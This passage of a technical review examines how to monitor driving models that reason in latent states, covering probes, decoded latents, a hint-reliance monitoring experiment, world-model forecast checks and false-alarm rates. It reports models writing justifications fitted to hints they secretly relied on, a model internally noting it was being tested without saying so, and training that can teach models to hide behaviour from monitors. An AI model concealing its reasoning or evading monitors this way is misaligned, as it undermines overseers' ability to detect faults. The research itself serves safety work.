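| Compact tokens without assigned reasons and manoeuvres | 0.251 m, 1.374 m | 0.335 m, 1.545 m |
| Named actions | 0.216 m, 1.323 m | 0.309 m, 1.455 m |

Named actions, the most readable compact format, were also the most accurate. In X-Mind, by contrast, legible sketches brought almost no benefit. But the model with named actions also has separate network branches for reasoning and control, which may explain some of its advantage. In another of XPeng's tests, fine-tuning without that separation badly damaged the model's control of speed.

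The size of the gain is also uncertain. A separate ablation has the same lane-change errors without reasoning, 0.594 metres sideways and 1.822 metres along the road. Named actions reduce its sideways error only to 0.486 metres, or 0.452 with extra navigation data, and hardly change the error along the road. XPeng warns against comparing the two tables but doesn't explain why their baselines are identical. All the tests are open-loop.

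XPeng estimates the delay by adding 3.25 milliseconds per token to the time needed to produce the first one. On an H100, six tokens take between 39 and 66 milliseconds, depending on the length of the input, and 80 tokens of text take at least 279. Producing twelve plans a second allows 83 milliseconds for each. By the same formula, a 16-token sentence would also fit within that limit with the two shortest inputs, taking 71 and 80 milliseconds. With longer inputs, only the named actions would fit. These estimates exclude the time for other parts of the driving system.

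There is some reason to expect the path to depend on the named actions. During training, the planner receives the correct tokens, which XPeng derives partly from the recorded future. These tokens therefore contain information about the driver's choice that the images may not, such as whether the driver is about to change lanes to pass slow traffic. A planner that ignored them would make larger errors. Viveiros and colleagues saw a similar effect with questions about images, where a model relied on its latents once they contained information that the image didn't.

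The same method has the hindsight problem again, because vision-language models are given an action and then propose reasons for it. Software selects the reason the models agree on most, but several models can agree on a wrong reason.

XPeng doesn't report an editing test like the one suggested for Alpamayo's text. Such a test could change DECELERATE and HAZARD_YIELD to KEEP_SPEED and check whether the car still slows down. It might, because the planner can still draw on the images. If it did, a monitor could trust the tokens as a summary of the scene but couldn't rely on editing them to control the car.

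### A model that decodes its own latents

OneVL's decoders are separate networks that also receive the image. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both features with SELR, a method for question-answering models. The model first computes a few latents and gives an answer. Someone can then feed those latents back into the same model, without the image or the question, and ask it to explain them. Any details in the explanation that are specific to that question must therefore come from the latents.

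For questions about images, SELR uses three latents, one each for a summary, a description of the image and a reasoning step. GPT-4o rated the decoded summaries at 4.3, the descriptions at 3.3 and the reasoning at 3.4 for similarity to the reference texts. Heima, an older method that uses a separate and larger decoder for each latent, scored lower on all three, at 4.1, 2.7 and 3.2. SELR's reasoning, which would be most useful to a monitor, is still harder to recover than its summaries.

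Making the latents decodable didn't reduce accuracy. Across six image benchmarks, a model trained only to answer correctly averaged 61.5%, and one that also learned to decode its latents averaged 63.7%. On the school-level maths problems of GSM8K, SELR solved 42.5%, compared with 64.1% for a model that wrote out its steps, although the lay summary of *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* describes SELR as matching or beating text reasoning on vision and maths. The text model used over 150 tokens per problem, while SELR used six latents. When Zhao and colleagues limited the text model to six tokens, it solved 10.3%.

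Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the model's answer. For one version, the average rating was 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as evidence that the decoded text reflects the model's real reasoning.

However, the score for wrong answers is only 0.24. If the decoded text described how the model reached a wrong answer, it should contain the mistake and agree with that answer. The low score suggests that it usually doesn't, so the text is least useful as an explanation when the model is wrong. Disagreement between the text and the answer could still serve as a warning. A car whose decoded reasoning is "yield to the van" but whose path keeps the same speed deserves a closer look, even if nobody can tell which of the two reflects how the model interpreted the scene.

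As with OneVL, SELR's answers can also draw on the image and question directly, so the latents may be readable without being necessary.

Xiaomi has since moved toward a single network for driving and prediction. *DriveFoundry* (November 2026) describes Xiaomi-Drive-o1, which learns during pre-training to predict text and future image codes from one shared vocabulary. Its image predictions take a proposed action as an input, so the model could in principle generate an image of the expected result of a path before the car follows it. A separate action decoder produces the path, so a convincing image from this model would need the same editing test as OneVL's.

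## The hint experiment: monitoring a model whose reasoning is latent

OneVL's decoders can turn latents into words, but a reader of those words might still miss a fault. To test this, researchers have to choose a behaviour, determine when a model shows it, and count how often a monitor detects it. No published study seems to have done this for a driving model that reasons in latents. Tang and colleagues call verification the main challenge for models that simulate the future in latent states.

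The most similar driving study, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), monitors models that reason in text by checking whether the text and the path agree. This check can't be run on a latent-reasoning model, because it has no reasoning text. In the study, where the text was reliable, 27% of the paths that people had labelled as inconsistent with it were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, although false alarms were common and some unsafe paths agreed with the text.

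The best evidence on monitoring latent reasoning comes from small language models. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared how well monitors detect one behaviour in models that reason in text, in latent states, or not at all.

### Did the hint change the answer?

The behaviour is relying on a hint. The researchers put each question to a model twice, once as it stands and once with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is 1020". They then label the pair:

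Y = 1 if a_hint ≠ a_plain and a_hint = h; otherwise Y = 0

Here h is the suggested answer, and a_hint and a_plain are the model's answers with and without the hint. Suppose the question is how many days it takes to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, and the hint is 60. If the model answers 60 with the hint and 45 without it, the label is 1. If it answers 60 both times, the label is 0, because it reaches that answer without the hint.

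The monitor sees only the run with the hint, so it has to infer what the model would have answered without it. The hints are correct so that the monitor can't skip this inference. A wrong hint would rarely match the model's own answer, so a monitor could score well just by checking whether the answer equals the hint.

Unlike NVIDIA's consistency score for Alpamayo-R1, this label records influence rather than agreement.

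### Four versions of one small model

All the models start from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. One version answers directly, and another writes out its steps first. In mathematics, these steps are bare equations. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, compute six latent vectors before answering. CODI learns to match the internal state that a text-reasoning version has just before its answer. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that must reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent, so its latents get more direct supervision.

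The tasks are school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (ECQA). At first, hints made the latent models worse at mathematics. CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions further on examples with hints, saving copies during training to test the monitors on models that relied on hints to different degrees. After this training, CODI answered 94.5% of problems correctly with a hint and 54.4% without. Because the reliance on hints was deliberately trained, it might be easier to detect than a habit that a model picks up in ordinary training.

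The simplest monitor flags every answer that matches the hint. Another is a larger language model, Qwen3-14B, which judges the written reasoning without special training. A third is a language model fine-tuned to detect reliance on hints by reading the question and the model's visible output. For CODI and SIM-CoT, this monitor also received latents decoded with either SIM-CoT's decoder or the logit lens, which passes a latent through the model's own output layer and lists the most likely tokens. The last monitor is a probe on the model's activations at the answer tokens.

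The fine-tuned monitors and the probes learned from labelled examples, drawn from 1,500 mathematics problems and 1,090 common-sense questions.

The metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a higher score to a random case with the behaviour than to a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If two hint-reliant answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two independent ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the hint-reliant answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75.

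### Probes, written steps and decoded latents

The table gives averages over the saved copies. The figures for the familiar tasks are the published scores on new data minus the published changes, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Model | What the monitor reads | Maths | New maths | Questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
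| | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| | Logit lens and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| | Logit lens and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
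| | Decoder and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Probes on the answer's activations did best overall. They scored about 0.9 on mathematics for all four models. On common-sense questions, they clearly beat the text monitors for every model except SIM-CoT, for which the text monitors did nearly as well.

The probe's highest score, 0.94, was for the model that doesn't reason at all, so the signal evidently doesn't have to come from the reasoning. The probes relied mostly on the answer token. They may partly detect the model's uncertainty about the answer, which would correlate with relying on a hint but isn't the same thing. The monitors that read only the question and answer probably use a similar cue, since a correct answer to a problem too hard for a small model suggests that it used a hint.

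In mathematics, written reasoning helped with monitoring because when the model copied the hint, its answer often contradicted its own working. In one case, the last equation came to 80, but the model answered 60. The answer contradicted the last step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. Even Qwen3-14B, which had no training as a monitor, scored 0.88.

Common-sense questions allow more than one plausible argument, so the model could write a justification that fitted the hint. The reasoning did not mention the chosen option in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of the others. To check whether fitted justifications made hint use harder to detect, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with reasoning from a random question, so that it no longer matched the answer. The text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

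Decoded latents showed a similar pattern. In mathematics, the logit lens often produced numbers from the calculation, and reading them raised the fine-tuned monitor's score from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 for written reasoning. It didn't help on common-sense questions. SIM-CoT's decoder, which is meant to make the latents readable, was little use on either task. On a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, it produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" three times, followed by three slight variations. A reviewer would easily notice that this is nonsense, but the equivalent in a driving model might be "slow down for the vehicle ahead", which is uninformative but sounds right in most traffic.

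Decoding the latents into text also loses information. When the monitors could use only the reasoning, a probe on the mathematics models' latents mostly outscored a monitor reading the logit lens text.

### Performance on new data

The researchers also tested the monitors, unchanged, on new problems. On math problems (SVAMP), most scores fell only slightly. On questions about social situations (SIQA), the probe's score fell by 0.05 or 0.06 for the models with written reasoning or none, but by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT. The probe scored 0.53 on SIM-CoT, which is close to guessing.

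Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is latent. The results on familiar data support this, but those on new questions fit it less well, because both latent models lost far more than the other two. This matters for driving because a car's monitor has to work on roads missing from its training data. The experiment used one small base model and two latent methods, so it is hard to tell whether latent reasoning in general causes this weakness.

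The tests also leave out reinforcement learning, which most of the driving models in earlier sections go through. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the behaviour from that monitor, whether the monitor reads text or activations.

### Latents that a model can do without

Another difficulty with reading the latents themselves is that models often don't need them to answer questions about images, as Viveiros and colleagues found. One of those models, LVR, answered 68% of the questions in one benchmark correctly with its own latents and 76% when zeros replaced them.

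On another set of questions, however, replacing the latents with zeros cut the accuracy of one version of the Monet model from 76% to 41%. The same model scored 78% with no latents at all, so it didn't need their content, and the zeros must have disrupted it in some other way. Likewise, if a driving model's path changes after an unnatural edit to its latents, that doesn't prove that the original latents mattered.

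The models can use latents when there is a reason to. Viveiros and colleagues trained one on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with latents that encoded a picture of the rotation. It solved 86% of the puzzles with the correct latents and between 25% and 30% with uninformative ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It had learned to rely on the picture but couldn't produce it, so it solved only 33% with latents it generated itself.

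In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what helps if the content of the latents doesn't. These models put learned markers before and after their latents. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly with latents and incorrectly without them. In most settings of two of the three methods tested, the model still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly with only the markers and nothing between them. Changing the latents' content changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

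The researchers also copied latents from one question into another. If the latents carried the answer, the model should have tended to switch to the source question's answer. It did so in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance. Latents collapsing into the same vector can't fully explain this result, because one of the models tested had latents that varied clearly from image to image.

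Park and colleagues got a similar result with UniVLR. Replacing its latents changed its accuracy by at most half a percentage point when the model had normal access to the image, but its accuracy collapsed when they forced all image information through the latents.

As with LaST-VLA, if the planner works from the image rather than the latents, even a correct reading of the latents doesn't show what the car will do. The reading could still be useful, because the monitor in the hint experiment only has to detect a behaviour, and a latent can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. But that correlation has to be measured, and it may not hold on unfamiliar roads.

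It is safer to place a probe at a point that the decision has to pass through. In the hint experiment, this was the answer token. In a car, it would be the states from which the action decoder computes the path, rather than latents that the decoder can bypass.

### Probes in robots and simulated cars

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a probe to predict when a robot arm is about to fail. The probe reads the internal states of the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model at each step and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. The probe runs in 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 54 milliseconds for the robot model, so a probe of this kind would be fast enough for a car.

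The probe needs examples of failure. A commercial vision-language model reviewed videos of 3,180 attempts and marked the moment each failed attempt went wrong, at about one cent per failure. The researchers trained the probe on the steps before that moment, because later steps would teach it to recognize a failure that has already happened.

The early-detection score runs from 0 to 100 and includes only alarms raised by the time of the failure, at thresholds with at most 40% false alarms. Random alarms would score about 20. In simulation, the probe scored 67.8 on familiar tasks and 39.0 when the test required a skill missing from its training. On a real robot, it scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on new ones, not much better than random alarms. The probe still beat the competing methods in four of the six tests on new tasks.

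The researchers also looked for thresholds that would keep both false alarms and missed failures within target rates, and reported when none could. On familiar tasks, every threshold that passed this procedure met its targets. On new tasks, false alarms stayed within the target rate in only 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the target.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on three simulated driving policies, none of which is a VLA or reasons in latents. The probes decode other vehicles' expected positions on a coarse grid, one to four seconds ahead, from a policy's internal states. In a policy that imitates human drivers, the signal for the other vehicle became clear only in the last ten steps, or one second, before a collision. At 60 km/h the car covers 16.7 metres in that second, but it needs about 20 metres to stop even when braking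 hard at 7 metres per second squared.

If the driving model doesn't represent the van as a threat until a second before impact, a monitor that reads only the model's states can't warn any earlier, even with a better probe. A radar or a separate forecasting model could give an earlier warning.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues also edited the states that represent the other vehicle, then probed the policy's own plan again. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, and at similar rates for the other two policies. This is good evidence that the plans used those states, and LCDrive, DynVLA and OneVL still lack this kind of test. However, the test measured the plan as decoded by another probe, not how the car then drove.

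### Translating internal activity into text

A probe tests for one property that someone chose in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is working on tools that describe a model's internal state in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first turns an activation vector into a description, and the second rebuilds the vector from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the reward.

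The method requires no labelled failures or reference explanations. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested, but this didn't appear in its output. Because the training doesn't directly reward truthful or readable descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into reading models' internal states. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. He gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect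 a model's activations directly.

These are language models, whose states mostly concern things that words can express, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's translation method would work on a driving model. OneVL's text decoder can describe a van from the camera image alone. Anthropic's method would guard against this because its second network has to rebuild the vector from the description, and a plausible guess from the picture wouldn't be enough. But a description such as "van on the left, moving right" may omit a half-metre difference that decides whether the path is safe. Both networks also start as copies of the model they explain, so they would probably suit an investigation after a drive better than a check during one.

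*Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wulff, Lanza and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method that also needs no failure labels. It groups similar internal states of a robot VLA, then uses a vision-language model to name what the examples in each group have in common. The method describes what the robot model is doing but doesn't raise alarms.

### A hint experiment for a car

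Nobody has tested how far these results carry over to driving, so what follows is inference.

Choosing a path is more like answering a common-sense question than solving a mathematics problem, because many reasons can support the same trajectory. A wrong reason for braking can still be consistent with the path, so monitors that check for contradictions should do worse than they did in mathematics. Latents that encode positions in metres, like GeoVLDrive's, are a partial exception, because software can calculate whether a path runs into a predicted position.

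Probes don't depend on a visible contradiction, but they need labelled examples of the failure they are meant to detect. The hint experiment got its labels easily, by running each question twice. A driving experiment could do the same by running the model once with the van in the images and once with the van edited out. If the car brakes only in the first run, the van caused the braking.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, have done the editing part with Alpamayo 1. They removed objects one at a time from 210 road scenes and measured how far the average predicted path moved. Removing a red light moved it by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 for a green one. But when they repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis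 racket. They also gave the model only a single still image from one camera, far less than its normal input.

To get labels from such a test, a researcher would need to run each scene many times and count a change only if it is clearly larger than the change from a new random seed. The researcher could then train probes on one set of cities and test them on another, using a text-reasoning and a latent-reasoning version of the same driving model. Comparing the two versions would show how much monitorability a carmaker loses by dropping the text.

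Even with a good AUROC in that test, a monitor would still be far from usable as an alarm. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of dangerous plans but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Its AUROC would be about 0.95, as high as anything in the table above. In a million plans, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At ten plans a second, the car would get a false alarm about every ten seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row or agreement from radar would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

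Labels are hardest to get for the failures that matter most. Cut-ins are rare in recorded driving, crashes are rarer, and a failure that no one has thought of would have no labels at all. A developer can produce thousands of cut-ins and crashes in simulation, but a probe trained there would have to work on real streets, and the robot probe struggled with new tasks even on the same robot.

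## Drive-WM and WoTE: automated checks on predicted futures

Software can check a predicted scene for danger by measuring the gap between two vehicles or running an ordinary object detector on it. This requires fewer labelled failures than training a probe to recognize dangerous plans. Some driving models already use such checks to choose among their candidate paths.

### Drive-WM: a video for each candidate path

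Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Driving into the Future*, introduced Drive-WM, an early example. An existing planner called VAD proposes a path for each of three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right. For each path, Drive-WM generates a video of what the cameras around the car would record. A detector then looks for road users in the video, and another network looks for lane lines and kerbs. From their output, software calculates two rewards and multiplies them:

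reward = object reward × map reward

The object reward rises with the distance to other road users. The map reward is higher for paths that keep away from the kerb and follow the centre of the lane. The planner multiplies the two rewards and selects the path with the highest product.

| Source of the command on nuScenes | Average L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
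| Random choice | 1.02 m | 0.93% |
| Drive-WM's choice | 0.80 m | 0.26% |

Drive-WM's choice works nearly as well as the correct command. But a random command is a weak baseline, since a real car gets its route from a navigation system. The test shows that software can tell from generated video which of three manoeuvres fits the road, but noticing that a van has begun to drift is a much finer judgement.

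Detectors also work less well on generated images. The object detector's mean average precision was 37.8 out of 100 on real nuScenes images and 20.7 on Drive-WM's images. In that test, Drive-WM received the vehicles' positions as input, whereas it has to predict them when forecasting for a planner. If the detector finds no vehicle in the lane, the van may be absent, or Drive-WM may have drawn it badly or left it out.

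Wang and colleagues publish no timings. Each video takes 50 rounds of noise removal, and every candidate path needs its own video.

### WoTE: 256 forecasts in 19 milliseconds

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model*, replaced the videos with forecasts seen from above. Their model, WoTE, combines camera images and a laser scan into a small BEV map of learned features. It starts from 256 typical human paths and adjusts each to the scene. For every adjusted path, a world model predicts the BEV features two seconds ahead and then, from those, four seconds ahead. A reward network takes in the present and predicted features and outputs six scores, which WoTE combines:

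score = 0.1 × log r_im + 0.5 × log NC + 0.5 × log DAC + log(5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP)

Here r_im measures resemblance to human driving, and the other five are predictions of the components of PDMS. The path with the highest score wins. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the sum, which would make the highest score the worst.)

Like LCDrive, WoTE has to learn about paths that nobody drove. It gets their outcomes from a traffic simulator, which plays each path forward, draws the resulting scene from above and calculates the five PDMS components. During training, a decoder turns the predicted features into a map of roads, vehicles and pedestrians, which is compared with the simulator's map. A car could also run the decoder while driving, and a monitor could apply the cell check to its output. But, as in OccWorld, the model chooses a path using the features, not the decoded map.

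| How WoTE chooses its path | PDMS | Collision component |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring of candidates | 81.0 | 96.4 |
| Scores from the present scene | 83.2 | 97.1 |
| Scores with a forecast at 4 s | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| Scores with forecasts at 2 s and 4 s | 85.6 | 98.0 |

About half of the total gain comes from scoring several paths, and the forecasts add the rest. With longer training, WoTE scored 88.3 according to the results table but 87.1 according to the text. The benefit was small in the closed-loop Bench2Drive simulator, where WoTE completed 31.4% of 220 routes, three more than the model it was built on (30.0%).

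The whole cycle takes 18.7 milliseconds on a data-centre card. Using 64 candidates instead of 256 saves only 1.5 milliseconds, because the card processes them in parallel. At 15 metres a second, the car travels 28 centimetres in one cycle, so computing time is no obstacle to this kind of check.

### World4Drive: ranking without a readable scene

*World4Drive* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does the same job with latent states. It proposes six paths for the current command and predicts a future latent state for each. During training, software compares the six predictions with the latent state computed from the real later images, and a score network learns to pick the closest one. On the road there are no later images yet, so the car follows the path with the highest score.

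In World4Drive's tests on nuScenes, the collision rate was 0.36% with several candidate paths but no world model, 0.26% with a world model but only one candidate, and 0.16% with both. The drop from 0.26% to 0.16% is about six samples. World4Drive's PDMS is 85.1, against 83.8 for LAW, an earlier latent world model. Zheng and colleagues don't report World4Drive's delay. The model doesn't output a readable scene, so their illustrations show the dataset's labels instead.

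World4Drive's scores come from a softmax, which turns six raw values s₁ to s₆ into shares that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₆))

A monitor can't set an alarm threshold on this score. Lowering all six raw values by the same amount leaves every share unchanged, so if all six paths lead into the van, one of them still gets the highest share, perhaps 0.9. The score also measures which future most resembles the one that followed the human driver's choice, which is related to safety but not the same.

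### Choosing the best path is not an alarm

WoTE's collision score is more useful for this purpose, because the network learns it for each path separately. A monitor could compare it with a fixed limit. WoTE doesn't do this, and its formula can favour a path with a substantial predicted risk. In this made-up example, the van may cut in. Both paths stay on the road (DAC 0.99) and are comfortable (C 1).

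| Path | r_im | NC | TTC | EP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.59 |
| Keep speed | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.84 |

The model chooses the path that keeps speed, because better progress and closer resemblance to human driving outweigh the lower collision score. If an NC of 0.80 corresponds to a 20% chance of a crash, any sensible alarm would reject that path. A correct ranking is enough to choose a path, but an alarm needs scores that represent the same risk in every scene, and a fallback for when no path passes.

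*CoSel* (2026) describes a planner with such a limit. It predicts several possible movements for each road user and checks whether the car's outline would overlap theirs. The probability that a path stays clear is

P = Π_i [(1 − e_i) + e_i × Σ_m w_im × s_im]

where e_i is the probability that road user i is really there, w_im is the probability of its movement m, and s_im is 1 if the outlines stay apart and 0 if they overlap. Suppose a van is there with a probability of 0.95 and has a 40% chance of cutting in. Its factor is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62, so the risk from the van is 38%.

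The software rejects paths whose predicted risk exceeds a set limit. In simulated towns that were new to the predictor, collisions occurred in 24% of cases with a predicted risk of 0.35. The predictor overestimated the risk at that level, but a developer can account for this when choosing the limit. The formula also treats road users as independent, which is wrong when one driver brakes because of another.

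### How many dangers the forecasts catch

Three projects from November 2026 measured this in different ways. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) plans in the CARLA simulator. For each decision, it considers 270 action sequences, each 1.6 seconds long, and a world model predicts their outcomes as latent states. A small network called the risk head converts each outcome into the probability that the car will have collided by then. The planner subtracts 50 times the average probability from the sequence's expected reward. Each decision takes 22 milliseconds. The input is a top-down picture that the simulator draws from its own data, so the car never misjudges where a vehicle is.

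Qu and colleagues tested the risk head by replaying crashes that other simulated drivers had caused, counting an alarm when its predicted probability passed 50%. They then repeated the test on SAFER's own crashes.

Jev-AD, introduced in *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026), predicts vehicle positions in metres. A small language model takes a written list of nearby vehicles and predicts how they will move over two seconds for each action the car could take, such as braking or changing lane. Ordinary code checks these predictions for collisions and calculates how soon two vehicles would collide at their current speeds. It labels an action dangerous if that time is under 1.5 seconds. The test replayed recorded motorway traffic in a simulator.

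*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests models that generate video. For each of 100 real crashes recorded on dashcams, the researchers gave each model the frame from half a second before impact and the path the car then took. They checked by eye whether the generated video contained a crash. They compared two existing models, Vista and GEM, with their own neutral world model, whose training data also included accident videos.

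They also recorded a person driving a research van toward a pedestrian dummy on a cart. Afterwards, each model generated one video for driving on and another for braking, and software picked the better action. In the table, failing to brake for the dummy counts as a missed danger, and braking before the dummy moved counts as a false alarm.

| Forecast | Test | Dangers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
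| SAFER | Other drivers' crashes, simulator | 95–97% in the last second | None in 4,500 decisions |
| SAFER | Its own crashes, simulator | 4% with vehicles, 5% with pedestrians | None in 300 stretches of driving |
| Jev-AD | Replayed motorway traffic | 93% | 10% |
| Constant speed and direction | Replayed motorway traffic | 92% | 17% |
| Vista | Dashcam crashes | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | Dashcam crashes | 12% | 2% |
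| Neutral world model | Dashcam crashes | 86% | 8% |
| Vista | Van recordings | 30% | 0% |
| Neutral world model | Van recordings | 100% | 10% |

None of these forecasts controlled a car on a road. The van test came closest, but it had only six trials of ten decisions each, and a person drove.

A low false-alarm rate is of little use without a good detection rate. *ReAP* (2026), a paper on robot monitors, averages the detection rate with the share of safe runs that raise no alarm. By that measure, SAFER's risk head would score about 52% on its own crashes, compared with 50% for guessing.

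Jev-AD's learned forecast is only slightly better at finding danger than a simple forecast that assumes every vehicle keeps its speed and direction. Its main advantage is fewer false alarms. At Jev-AD's false-alarm rate, the simple forecast would detect 85% of the dangerous actions. The system crashed in 48.2% of 500 driving episodes without any forecast, 2.8% with the learned forecast and 1.8% with the simple one. These results show a large benefit from having a forecast, but they don't show that a learned forecast makes the car safer than a simple one.

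### Three ways to check a forecast

| Check | What software compares | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Plan check | The planned path and the predicted scene | Before the car carries out the plan |
| Sensor check | The predicted scene and an independent perception system | At the next sensor reading |
| Outcome check | The predicted scene and later camera images | When the predicted moment comes |

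The plan check is the oldest of the three ideas. According to *Drive the Thoughts*, earlier monitors compared a planner's path with the predicted motion of surrounding traffic and handed control to a fallback when the two conflicted. This check only tests whether the plan fits the forecast, so it would pass a path through a van that the forecast left out.

A sensor check can expose that omission. A radar measures the van's position and speed, and software projects its motion one second ahead. If the forecast shows an empty lane where this projection places the van, one of them is wrong, and the car should treat the lane as occupied until the monitor can determine which one. The radar can't measure the future, so this check is weakest when the van's driver does something new.

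The two systems must also fail in different situations, and Jev-AD's replayed traffic offers some encouraging evidence that they do. The car crashed in 14 episodes with the learned forecast and in 9 with the constant-speed one, but only 4 episodes ended in a crash with both. This suggests that a crude second predictor is worth having, though it doesn't prove that a constant-speed alarm would have prevented the other ten crashes with the learned forecast, because the two versions made different choices along the way.

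A monitor can sometimes do without the model's internal states. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests how well different signals predict which of VAD's plans will be far from the human driver's path. The planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion together gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for a probe on the planner's latents. Adding the latents to these signals brought no clear improvement. However, distance from the human's path is an open-loop error, not a driving failure. For failures in simulation, *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.833 for a probe predicting two seconds ahead, compared with 0.715 for a monitor based on consistency over time.

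The outcome check works for any forecast, not just FSDrive's frames, because later images show whether the van crossed the lane line. But no image can confirm a statement in a text trace that the car braked because of the van.

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the idea of using prediction errors to detect a changed environment back to 2006. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) applies it to driving videos. One of its networks learns to predict the next frame of normal driving, and a large difference from the real frame suggests an anomaly. This comparison works best for events that change much of the image. It could miss a distant pedestrian or flag a shadow across the road. Comparing the positions of detected objects would avoid some of these errors.

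*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tests a world model's anomaly scores on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, under faults that include darkness, blur, a steering bias and a steering delay. A monitor can detect darkness or blur from a single image. The steering faults leave each image looking normal, so the monitor has to check whether the car is moving as commanded.

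An outcome check can only test the forecast for the path the car took, so WoTE's forecasts for the other 255 candidate paths remain untested. If the model wrongly predicted that braking would cause a crash, and the car therefore kept its speed, no later image would reveal the mistake.

### Seven false alarms an hour

Suppose a monitor checks the plan twice a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe plans. In an hour of safe driving, it raises

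2 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 7.2 false alarms

This is too many if each one makes the car brake hard. The monitor could wait one second to check whether later images match the forecast, but at 15 metres a second the car travels 15 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 16 metres, so waiting nearly doubles the stopping distance.

A compromise is to act only after two alarms in a row, which delays the response by half a second, or 7.5 metres of travel. Consecutive images are nearly the same, so whatever causes one false alarm is likely to cause another. If half of all false alarms repeat, the car still brakes for no reason three or four times an hour, compared with about once in 139 hours if false alarms were independent.

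Published tests are too small to establish rates this low. SAFER raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions, but even if those decisions were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.07%, or nearly five false alarms an hour at two checks a second. The uncertainty is larger still because the decisions come from only 150 short stretches of driving. At that checking rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 8% of plans, the neutral world model's rate on dashcam clips, would raise a false alarm about every six seconds.

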